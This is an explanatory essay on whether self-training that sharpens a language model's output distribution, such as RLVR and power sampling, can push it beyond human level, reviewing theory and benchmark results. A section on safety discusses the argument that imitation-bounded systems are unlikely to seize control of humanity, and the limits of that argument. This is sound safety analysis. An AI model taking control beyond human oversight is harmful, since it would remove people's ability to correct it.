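# Does self-training that only sharpens a model keep it at human level?

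## What is the argument from sharpening to a human-level ceiling?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each prompt x, the model defines a distribution π(y | x) over all possible answers y, and asking the same question twice means drawing from it twice. One answer may come up in 60% of draws, another in 5%, and a third once in a million.

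Developers shape this distribution in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to each token that came next in the text. This trains the network to imitate the text. A perfect imitator would continue a half-finished proof the way people who write such proofs do, with the same mistakes at the same rates.

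Later the developers train the model on its own output. They have it answer many questions, select or score the answers, and adjust the parameters so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. This is self-training, and the base model is the model as it stood just before it. (Engineers often reserve "base model" for a network fresh from pretraining. The broader usage follows Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, whose base model may already have gone through other rounds of training.)

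The current debate centres on a form of self-training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks an answer, such as a proof checker, a set of unit tests for code, an experiment, or a comparison with the known result of a maths problem. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop. The model receives a question and generates a group of candidate answers. The verifier returns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. The model's parameters are then updated to make the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces RLVR to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, and the method has since become standard for mathematical reasoning.

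People disagree about what self-training does. On the sharpening account, it only makes the model more reliable at giving answers it could already give. One might then conclude that a system that learned from people, and then only became more reliable at what it had learned, should not exceed human level.

### Two senses of "sharpening"

Researchers use "sharpening" to mean two different things. To see the difference, suppose a base model, asked for 17 × 24, answers 398 in 50% of draws, 408 (the correct answer) in 30%, and other numbers in the rest.

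In the strict sense, the sense of Huang and colleagues, sharpening shifts probability toward the answers that the model itself scores highest, with no outside feedback. The score is a self-reward, a number computed from the model alone, and the simplest choice is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer. Suppose the developers draw ten answers, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train the model on what they kept. They will keep 398 unless none of the ten draws produced it, which happens about once in a thousand times. After enough rounds the model answers 398 nearly always. Had the 50% belonged to 408, the same procedure would have made the model nearly perfect on this question. Strict sharpening therefore helps only where the most probable answers are also the good ones, which Huang and colleagues found to be often the case on reasoning tasks. (Their formal theory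 of when it works belongs to the next section.)

In the loose sense, sharpening is any training that only raises the probability of answers the base model already samples, and training with a verifier can qualify. If a calculator checks the ten draws, about three give 408 and earn a reward of 1. The update favours them, and after enough rounds the model answers 408 nearly always. The base model already gave 408 30% of the time, so training added no new answer, but the choice of 408 over 398 came from the calculator.

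It is easy to confuse the two senses when arguing about ceilings. Huang and colleagues remark that self-improvement without external feedback cannot create information that is not already in the model. This applies to the procedure that settled on 398 but not to the one with the calculator, because each calculator check adds a small piece of outside information, whether or not it proves useful.

Sharpening and training for correctness also behave differently in practice. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compares them in the same reinforcement learning set-up, changing only the reward. When the reward was the likelihood the base model assigned to an answer, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached 63.5% on a standard set of maths problems if training was stopped early. It fell to 19.6% by the end of training, because the base model's likeliest answers tend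 to be short. The same model finished at 66.9% when it was rewarded for correctness. The experiments covered only maths and models of three to four billion parameters, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger systems.

Whether RLVR amounts to sharpening in the loose sense is an empirical question, usually tested with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each draw, its chance of solving it within k draws is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 1% for one draw and about 92% for 256. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large k roughly measures which problems it can solve at all. Sharpening alone should therefore raise pass@1 but not pass@k at large k.

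### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The base model's solutions derive from human data.
2. Self-training only moves probability among those solutions.
3. Solutions derived from human data are at most human-level.
4. So the trained system is at most human-level.
5. So safety arguments that rest on imitation still apply to it.

Steven Byrnes (2026) defends Premise 1 in *LLMs Are Still Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning, Not RL*. He roughly estimates that RLVR could use half of all training compute and still supply only about 0.01% of the information the model gets from training. In his view, the model learns the whole stock of human ideas through imitation, and RLVR then adjusts the result slightly. One commenter on the post objected that some bits matter far more than others. A general method of reasoning might take very few bits and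 change nearly everything the model can do, while a fact about which pastry a bakery is known for has no bearing on how the model reasons.

There is a second difficulty with premise 1, which I think gets less attention than it deserves.

Imitation works on text from any source. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers can apply the same objective to human-written answers, to the output of a search procedure, or to samples that a reward has already filtered. The twenty RLVR models that Yang (2026) examined in *What Outcome RL Buys* all started from "thinking" models, whose abilities distillation (training on the answers of another model) had already widened. Calling such a base model's solutions "human-derived" needs some argument. Testing premise 1 means finding out where the training data came from and how much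 of the finished model's ability traces back to the part that people wrote.

Premise 2 is true by definition of any training that only sharpens a model, but it is an open question whether the training that developers run only sharpens. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that it does. In their tests, RLVR models did better at pass@1, but base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds, and the reasoning abilities of the trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same claim, "RL sharpens. It does not expand", but bases it on a three-dollar experiment with 30 problems, which is weak evidence for such a general claim. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues instead that RLVR builds complex reasoning paths absent from the base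 model by improving the small steps that make them up, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still under debate. Part of the difficulty is that the word "already" could mean any probability above zero or an appearance within some stated number of samples. The relevant evidence for premise 2 comes from comparing a trained model with its own base on the same problems, with many samples from each.

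Premise 3 comes from an older field, imitation learning, in which a robot or a game-playing program learns by copying demonstrations. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, treats the demonstrations as an upper bound on the learner's performance, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a performance "ceiling" set by their quality. An imitator's training measures only how closely it matches the demonstrator, so improving on the demonstrations requires a separate measure of performance. "The level of the demonstrations" is a clear notion in robotics, where there is often one demonstrator or a few of similar skill, but it is less clear for human text, which has millions of authors.

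### Which humans?

"Human level" can mean at least three things here. It can mean the typical demonstrator, the sort of person who wrote the average text on the subject. It can mean the person who is best at the task. Or it can mean a large group whose members have time to split up a problem, correct each other and build on earlier results.

Suppose 100 people answer 1,000 questions. On each question, a random 60 of them give the right answer and the other 40 give a wide range of wrong ones. Each person scores about 60%, and the best scores a few points higher. A model that perfectly imitates the group, giving each answer as often as the people do, also scores about 60%. Sharpening in the strict sense makes the model always give its most probable answer, so it then scores 100%. It needs no verifier and gives only answers that someone in the group gave. Its score is higher than any individual's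 and equal to what the group would get by majority vote.

The example shows that premises 1 and 2 can both hold while the ceiling at the best individual does not. It depends heavily on the mistakes being scattered, because sharpening entrenches any mistake that most of the 100 people share. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version in an idealised setting. A model that exactly reproduces the mixture of its experts can never outscore the best of them, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Drawing mostly from the model's most probable answers in effect takes a majority vote among the experts, and the model can then sometimes outscore the best one. How often real human data allows this is a separate question.

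The argument therefore depends on whose ability counts as human level. If it is the typical demonstrator's, the ceiling would be low and the conclusion dramatic, but premise 3 is hard to believe because the data also contains experts' work. If it is the best individual's, premise 3 is plausible for any single answer, since some person could have written it. Premise 3 is less plausible for the system as a whole. Nobody is both the best chemist and the best tax lawyer, so a model that learned from both might outperform any one person across the two fields, even if some human could have written each of its answers.

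Premise 3 is most secure when the ceiling is set by the large group, but the conclusion then rules out the least. As an example of what a group can do with time, Byrnes says that mathematicians collectively went from having no number theory to the Langlands program (a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other branches of mathematics) in about 200 years. A system could stay below that ceiling and still outdo every living mathematician, and it might get there in days. Evidence on premise 3 comes from models trained only on data from people of known skill. Researchers can compare such a model's performance with that of the average member of the pool, the best member and the pool's combined judgement.

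### From a ceiling to safety

Step 4 follows from the first three premises only if "human-level" keeps the same meaning throughout. Mittal and colleagues note that gains from sharpening alone would eventually level off at a point that depends on the quality of the pretrained distribution. This is a limit relative to the base model, and premises 1 and 3 are needed to make it a limit relative to people. The ceiling also does not apply to all reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with game-playing programs that discovered new strategies and surpassed human players. Byrnes adds that AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of human play in training runs of 72 hours. AlphaZero did not start from human games, so premise 1 never applied to it. Testing step 4 requires comparing trained systems directly with the best people, or teams of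 them, on tasks where someone can check who did better.

Step 5 concerns imitation-bounded designs, meaning systems intended to be safe because they do only what their human demonstrators might do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the safety case for pure imitators and answer six arguments against it. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and training pushes toward what they call "indistinguishability from humans". Their earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), gives a formal counterpart for one kind of imitator. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the paper bounds how likely it is with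 the imitator in charge.

The inference from step 4 to step 5 can fail in two ways. First, a ceiling on competence limits how well a system performs, but the safety argument depends on which things it does, and a system of ordinary ability could still act in ways no person would. Second, Cohen and Hutter's observation is about individual people. Organised groups have done much that no individual could, so a ceiling at the level of a large group with time to work supports the safety argument much less.

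Step 5 also extends the argument from pure imitators to systems that have had further training, and this extension needs its own support. Developers often penalise a model more the further its distribution moves from the base model's, hoping to keep its behaviour familiar. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this penalty is unreliable when the base model is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. The evidence that bears on step 5 consists of proofs and experiments, like those in this paper, on whether a system that stays close to a model of human behaviour also stays within the range of things humans do.

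## What does sharpening do to a model's answers?

Strict sharpening, guided only by the model's own scores, moves probability among answers the model already ranks. It is not obvious why that should improve anything. Huang and colleagues begin from this puzzle, which comes from a basic theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the correct answers to a set of questions, M the base model and M′ the model after self-training. If the developers make M′ from M alone, adding only random numbers and questions that give no hint of the answers, then

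I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Self-training can lose information about the correct answers, but it cannot add any. Yet models trained this way often get more answers right.

Huang and colleagues reply that the gain is computational. A phone book sorted by surname contains the owner of every number, but finding the owner of a particular number means reading through the whole book. Re-sorting it by number makes the lookup quick without adding any facts. Similarly, computing the probability a language model gives to one complete answer is quick, but finding the most probable answer means searching a space that grows exponentially with length. This problem is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. So a model can rank a good answer above all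 others and still rarely produce it. Sharpening does the search during training so that ordinary sampling finds the answer afterwards.

### The target and two ways to reach it

The theory uses the simplest self-reward, r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x). Write y*(x) for the answer to which the base model gives the highest probability. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

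where the outer probability is over prompts x. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model must give the base model's top answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. Correctness appears nowhere in this definition.

Huang and colleagues analyse two algorithms. The first, fine-tuning on the best of N, is the procedure from the multiplication example, with N draws for each of n prompts. If the model's top answer has a probability of 0.40, it appears in about 99.4% of batches of ten draws, and the procedure selects it whenever it appears.

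The second algorithm is reinforcement learning on the self-reward, with a penalty for drifting from the base model. It looks for the distribution π that maximises

E_π[ r(y | x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. The solution to problems of this form is well known: multiply each base probability by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the total is one. Here the reward is itself the logarithm of the base probability, so exp(r/β) is just π_base^(1/β), and the optimum is

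π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Training therefore raises every probability to a power and rescales. The exponent is 4 when β is 1/3 and 16 when β is 1/15. As β shrinks toward zero, the exponent grows without limit, and all the probability ends up on y*.

### Sharpening toward truth or error

Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.40, a second 0.35, and five others 0.05 each. Raising these probabilities to a power changes them as follows.

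| Exponent | First answer | Second answer | Five others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | under 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.11 | almost 0 |

If the first answer is correct and the second is a common error, accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 63% and then to 89%. If the two are swapped, so that the common error starts at 40%, the numbers in the table stay the same because the procedure depends only on probabilities. At exponent 16, the model then gives the wrong answer 89% of the time.

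The swapped case has a wrinkle. Accuracy first rises, from 35% to 42% at exponent 2, and only then falls, to 37% and finally 11%. Mild sharpening helps even though the top answer is wrong, because it clears away the five rare answers before the error takes over. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the general rule. As the exponent α increases, accuracy on a prompt changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability:

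d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, log π_base),

computed under the distribution as sharpened so far. In the swapped example this covariance starts out positive, since the correct answer is more probable than most of its rivals, and turns negative just after exponent 2, when the error is the only serious rival left. As a control, Tomihari and Sato also sharpened a network with random weights. Its average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, and its accuracy on maths problems stayed at zero.

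Developers can repeat the procedure, each time treating the latest model as the new base. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the exponent relative to the original model goes 2, 4, 8, 16. Four rounds raise the probability of the first answer in the table to 0.89, and six raise it to more than 0.999. Squaring never changes which of two probabilities is larger, so the second answer cannot overtake the first however many rounds developers run. In the limit, the model always gives y* (or divides its probability among the top answers if they tie exactly).

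Strict sharpening therefore has a precise accuracy limit, which is the share of prompts on which the base model's most probable answer is correct. This limit can be well above or below the base model's average accuracy. On the example question, the limit is 100% and the base model's accuracy is 40%. With the labels swapped, the limit is 0% and the base model's accuracy is 35%. Real training only approximates this limit, because developers draw finitely many samples and changing the network's parameters for one prompt also changes its answers to others.

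### The cost of finding the top answer

An answer with probability p turns up about once in 1/p draws. Huang and colleagues average this waiting time over prompts and call the result the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x) ].

For the example question, the coefficient is 1/0.40, or 2.5. Because it averages inverses, it is very sensitive to prompts where the top answer has a low probability. If the top answer has probability one half on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 10,000. Long answers also raise it. If a model never gives any token more than a 90% chance, a 100-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9^100, so the coefficient is at least about 38,000. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) calls this quantity the "policy condition number" and uses cases of this kind to show that a single round of self-rewarding is unreliable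 when the coefficient is as large as the number of samples.

Huang and colleagues prove that some such cost is unavoidable for methods that learn about the base model only by drawing answers and reading off their probabilities. Let m be the total number of draws and Π the set of models the training could output, with log |Π| as a measure of how rich that set is. For the hardest sets Π with a coverage coefficient up to about C, any method that puts more than half the probability on the top answer, for all but a fraction ε of prompts, needs at least on the order of

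m ≳ C · log |Π| / ( ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)) )

draws. Fine-tuning on the best of N comes close to this minimum. Except with some small probability ρ, it produces an (ε, δ)-sharpened model from

m = O( C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²) )

draws, provided that Π contains a model that reproduces the best-of-N distribution. Both bounds grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient, apart from logarithmic factors, and both roughly quadruple when ε halves. (A variant that adjusts the number of draws to each prompt gets the 1/ε² down to 1/ε.) The δ in the upper bound matters little in practice. Once the top answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, is certain to find it.

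Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on the coverage coefficient. An algorithm with an exploration bonus tries unusual answers and uses regularities in their scores to find the highest-scoring one, rather than waiting for the base model to produce it. The number of samples it needs then depends on how complicated those regularities are. Huang and colleagues study a simple class of models in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of d features. For some of these models, the coverage coefficient is exponential in d, while exploration needs a number of samples only polynomial in d. The bound on that number is larger when the top answer is only slightly more probable than another. It grows with 1/γ², where the top answer is at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other. In the example above, γ is 1/7, which multiplies the bound by 49. Huang and colleagues call the case stylised,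 since anyone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them.

Exploration makes the search cheaper but leaves its target where it was, at the base model's own most probable answer.

A model sharpened all the way to its most probable answer can reliably give one that its base would practically never have produced, which matters for the ceiling argument. If the base spreads its probability very thinly, its top answer might have a probability of one in a billion and still be more likely than any other. So strict sharpening does not always count as sharpening in the loose sense, which only covers answers the base model already samples. Most practical methods never sharpen that far, because they start from answers sampled from the base model. *Power-SMC* (2026), which describes one such method, lists among its limitations that if the base model gives correct solutions negligible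 probability, "no amount of sharpening can recover them".

### Does choosing the likeliest answer work?

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on seven models, including four from Microsoft's Phi family, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The six tasks were two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles, and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the model and returned the one with the highest log-probability. This beat sampling a single answer for every model on every task. It did not always beat greedy decoding, but it did so for every model on at least one task, and on every task for at least one model.

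Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 draws. In some cases more draws made the results worse, and Huang and colleagues give two reasons. Some models were too weak on the task for their probabilities to be a good guide. In other cases the method favoured short answers, which leave no room for step-by-step reasoning. Short answers have higher probabilities because their probabilities are products of fewer factors. Mittal and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a model on the base model's likelihoods. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or choosing the most frequent final answer, generally gave larger improvements.

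Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the best of 50 of their own answers. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by about 19% relative to its own greedy decoding on the harder maths set, by 12% on the logic puzzles and by 2% on grade-school maths. Mistral-7B gained about 9% on the harder maths set, with a wide margin of error. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose pairs of model and task on which best-of-50 had already done well, and reported the best checkpoint from each training run. Still, they show that fine-tuning can give a model at least some of the benefit of a search over its own answers.

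### Whole answers and single tokens

A simple way to sharpen a language model is to lower its temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales at every step. The results differ from those of raising the whole answer's probability to a power, although the two operations look similar.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate this with a toy model that adds 2 and 2. Its first token is either PLAN, with probability 0.4, or GUESS, with probability 0.6. It gets the right answer 95% of the time after PLAN, when it calculates, and 55% of the time after GUESS. The four possible outcomes therefore have probabilities of 0.38 (plan, right), 0.02 (plan, wrong), 0.33 (guess, right) and 0.27 (guess, wrong). Low-temperature sampling with an exponent of 4 sharpens each token separately, so the probability of GUESS rises from 0.6 to about 0.84.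 Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 instead increases the probability of the planned right answer from 0.38 to 0.55. This happens because GUESS's probability is split between two outcomes, while nearly all of PLAN's is on one. Overall accuracy is 71% for the base model, 74% at low temperature and 86% with whole-answer sharpening.

Ji and colleagues prove that the two methods differ by exactly one factor at each step. To sharpen whole answers token by token, multiply each token's powered probability by

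ζ(token) = Σ π_base(continuation | token)^α,

where the sum runs over every way the text could continue. The factor is large when one continuation dominates and small when there are many middling ones. In the toy model it is about 0.81 for PLAN and 0.13 for GUESS, enough to reverse the preference. The sum has exponentially many terms, so nobody can compute it exactly for a real model.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided this problem by using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm from statistical physics. Their program generates an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything from that point on, and keeps either the old version or the new one, by a rule that favours the version with the higher probability. It does this ten times per block. If run for long enough, this process samples from the base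 distribution raised to the power α. Karan and Du call this power sampling and found that α = 4 worked best. It uses no training or verifier. Tomihari and Sato later pointed out that power sampling targets the same distribution that solves Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning problem, with α = 1 + 1/β.

Karan and Du compared power sampling from base models with the same models trained on maths problems using GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. Each method had one attempt per question. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, were as follows:

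| | MATH500 (competition maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched the GRPO model on maths and science, and did better on programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained for. When Karan and Du allowed many attempts per question, power sampling solved as many problems as the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer, which is a common side effect of reinforcement learning.

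The headline result has three caveats. Low temperature alone supplies about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500. On Phi-3.5-mini, another of the three base models, GRPO barely improved the maths score and lowered the programming score, so beating GRPO on that model means little. Power sampling also needs almost nine times as many tokens per answer. The experiment does establish that, at this scale and on these tests, a gain about as large as RLVR's was available from the base model's own probabilities. It leaves open whether GRPO reached its score in the same way.

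Later work made the method faster and used it in training. Ji and colleagues estimated the factor ζ from a few sampled continuations, which cut the running time by a factor of up to about ten and kept or improved accuracy, including on a 32-billion-parameter model. They also found that the method raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's MATH500 score by ten points before reinforcement learning but by only one point after it, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had already done most of the sharpening. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power samples for 500 problems. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 51% to 64% with ordinary sampling and reached 72% at low temperature, about the same as power sampling from the model before fine-tuning.

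### When the likeliest answer is the right one

This all assumes that more probable answers are more often correct. In support, Huang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones for every model and task they examined. But their comparisons pool answers to different questions, while sharpening only chooses among answers to the same question. If a model's answers to easy questions are both more probable and more often correct than its answers to hard ones, the pattern would appear even if probability were useless for making that choice.

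Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how probability relates to correctness across questions and among answers to the same question, using more than ten models and six benchmarks. Across questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation was negative as often as positive and averaged about zero, except on MATH500, where it averaged above zero. Karan and Du, Ji and colleagues, and Tomihari and Sato all report their main maths results for power sampling on MATH500. Power sampling also improves results on programming tests, so its benefit is not confined to MATH500, but the choice of that benchmark probably makes sharpening look more dependable than it is.

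The self-reward scores a whole text, whereas people care about the final answer. Suppose a model can reach the correct result by eight different derivations, each with probability 0.05, and also has one wrong derivation with probability 0.35. The correct result has a total probability of 0.40 and would win a majority vote over many samples. But if sharpening raises the probability of each text to the fourth power, the wrong derivation gets more than 99% of the probability, even though the base model was more likely to give the correct result.

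Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a related effect in real models. Power sampling could raise the total probability of correct texts but still make majority voting worse, by up to 18.5 percentage points, because it concentrated the samples on a few dominant paths. They recovered the losses by adjusting the strength of sharpening to each problem and protecting paths of moderate probability. Majority voting also works well with ordinary samples. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a vote among 16 answers from untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, level with the GRPO model. Such a vote is still sharpening in Huang and colleagues' sense, because it favors answers by a self-reward, the total probability of all texts that lead to the same result.

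Zenn and Geiping also found that the link between probability and correctness grows stronger as accuracy rises, both across benchmarks and across individual questions. They suggest that self-improvement without a verifier may need a base model that is already fairly accurate on the task, since otherwise each round would reinforce mistakes. Results on harder problems are consistent with this. In another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) built a more efficient power sampler that regenerates text from points where the model's uncertainty about what comes next rose suddenly. On the 2026 AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 4.8% to 13.1%, the best result among the five models they tried. On the easier MATH500, it raised the same model's score from 50% to 79%.

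## What would it mean to leave the support of human data?

According to the ceiling argument, self-training only moves probability among solutions the base model already has. People on both sides of the debate put this in terms of support, the set of answers that a distribution gives some probability. They ask whether training can take a model outside the support of its base model, or of the human text the base model learned from. The answer depends largely on how small a probability still counts as "some".

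### Exact support contains everything

For each position in a text, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A language model computes each token's probability from the exponential of a score. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token gets some probability. So does every finite text, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training changes the scores but doesn't bring any of these probabilities to zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that training can make an answer the model almost never gives into a common one without changing the exact support.

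If the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, has a proof short enough for a language model to print, then GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, already gives that proof a positive probability, and so does a network with random weights. If any positive probability counts as support, premise 2 holds for every training method, but premise 3 is false because the base model's "solutions" include ones that no person has found. Exact support therefore can't be the reason self-training would stay at human level.

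Decoding rules create the one exception. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before drawing the next one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These rules give the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero, and training can then bring a new answer into the support by lifting a single token over the threshold. But anyone can switch the rule off, so such a zero shows little about what the model has learned.

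### The data and the model fitted to it

The support of human data is a different set from the support of a model trained on it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

P_model = λ · P_human + (1 − λ) · Q.

Here P_human is the true distribution of human text, Q is spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. The Q term comes from the training penalty, which for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and grows without limit as that probability nears zero. Working out exactly which words people would never write next is very hard, so a model does better on new text if it leaves a little probability on every word.

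This small share adds up over a long answer. If Q supplies, say, 1% of the probability at each step, the chance that a 500-token answer contains at least one token drawn from Q is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. No person would have written most of those tokens there. By this count, models leave the support of human data all the time, and the text usually gets worse when they do. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it draws a word from outside its data, it has no useful statistics for what follows and produces gibberish. The ceiling argument is therefore only about leaving human support for something better.

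### Support under a sampling budget

A more useful notion counts only what turns up in practice. Wu and colleagues define a model's empirical support as the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified answer within a stated number of samples. Let s be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, adding up all the texts that would pass, and let n be the number of samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of solving the question at least once is, as with pass@k,

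1 − (1 − s)^n.

| Chance per sample, s | 1 sample | 1,000 samples | 8,192 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A question in the top row almost never enters the empirical support at 8,192 samples, which is a large number by the standards of this research. If training raises s from one in a million to one half, the model becomes 500,000 times more likely to answer correctly, but the exact support does not change.

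Under this definition, failure is weak evidence that a model cannot solve a question. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on s is still about 0.00037, or one in 2,700, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million failures. Whether a question enters the set also depends partly on luck. A question whose s equals 1/n enters in about 63% of runs. If researchers tested the same model twice and labelled the runs "before" and "after", such a question would appear as a gain 23% of the time and as a loss another 23%.

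Lucky guesses can also count as solutions. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has an s of 0.001. As the table's middle row shows, 8,192 guesses per problem would almost always include the correct answer. Real models do not guess uniformly, but Wu and colleagues warn that with many samples even rare false acceptances can affect the result, since many benchmarks check only the final answer.

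### The ceiling becomes a claim about cost

Under a limited sampling budget, whether a model "has" an answer depends on how many samples it takes to find it, which is 1/s on average for an answer with probability s. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a version of this for training. They use the density ratio, which is an answer's probability under the best trained model divided by its probability under the base model. If the largest such ratio is C, any algorithm that learns by sampling needs at least on the order of C samples in the worst case. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one half gives a density ratio of 500,000.

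Their theorem concerns simplified models in which only the last layer learns. Even in these models, the number of queries an algorithm must make to the outside source of reward can stay small however large C is, but a poor base model means the algorithm requires much more computation.

Ordinary RLVR faces this problem during training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that common training methods get no signal from a question when none of its sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, only about one in 60,000 batches of 16 samples will contain a correct answer.

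A defensible version of the ceiling is roughly that no affordable amount of sampling from a model of human text turns up answers better than the best people can give. This may be true of many problems, but it is a much weaker claim than the original because it depends on the price of computation, the quality of the base model and how cleverly one searches. Cheaper chips could therefore make it false even if the model stayed the same.

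### Strings, methods and concepts

People also disagree about what would have to be new. When someone multiplies two random 30-digit numbers, they almost certainly write out working that nobody has written before, but they use a method taught in schools. A system that did this reliably would produce strings that aren't in human data by using a method that is, and it would still outperform any person working by hand.

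A new method is a procedure, or a way of combining procedures, that the data does not contain. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If training raises the reliability of each step to 97%, the success rate becomes 54%. The density ratio is more than 500,000 for complete answers but less than two for each step. A modest improvement in familiar skills can therefore produce whole solutions that the base model would practically never reach. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the gains they observed, for instance in graph colouring, where a model must make many local choices that all fit together. They also suggest that some gains may come from the model learning to write its answers in the format the checker accepts.

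New concepts are rarer. Galois determined which polynomial equations have solutions in radicals by introducing a new kind of object, what we now call a group, that later methods relied on. A model trained only on text from before his time could generate his papers letter by letter, but with an extremely small probability. Even if self-training can make a sequence of 20 known steps reliable, it may not be able to make such a paper likely.

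The two sides often have different levels in mind. Yue and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, count solved problems. This is closest to the level of strings, grouped by whether the final answer passes, although they draw conclusions about reasoning. Their count would miss a new method for a problem the base model could already solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* argues for better small steps, which is a claim at the level of methods. Byrnes is mostly concerned with concepts. His Langlands example is about inventing ideas, and he would give little weight to a longer chain of known steps. All of them could be right. Training might make whole solutions reachable for the first time, even if those solutions use only methods and concepts that people had already written down.

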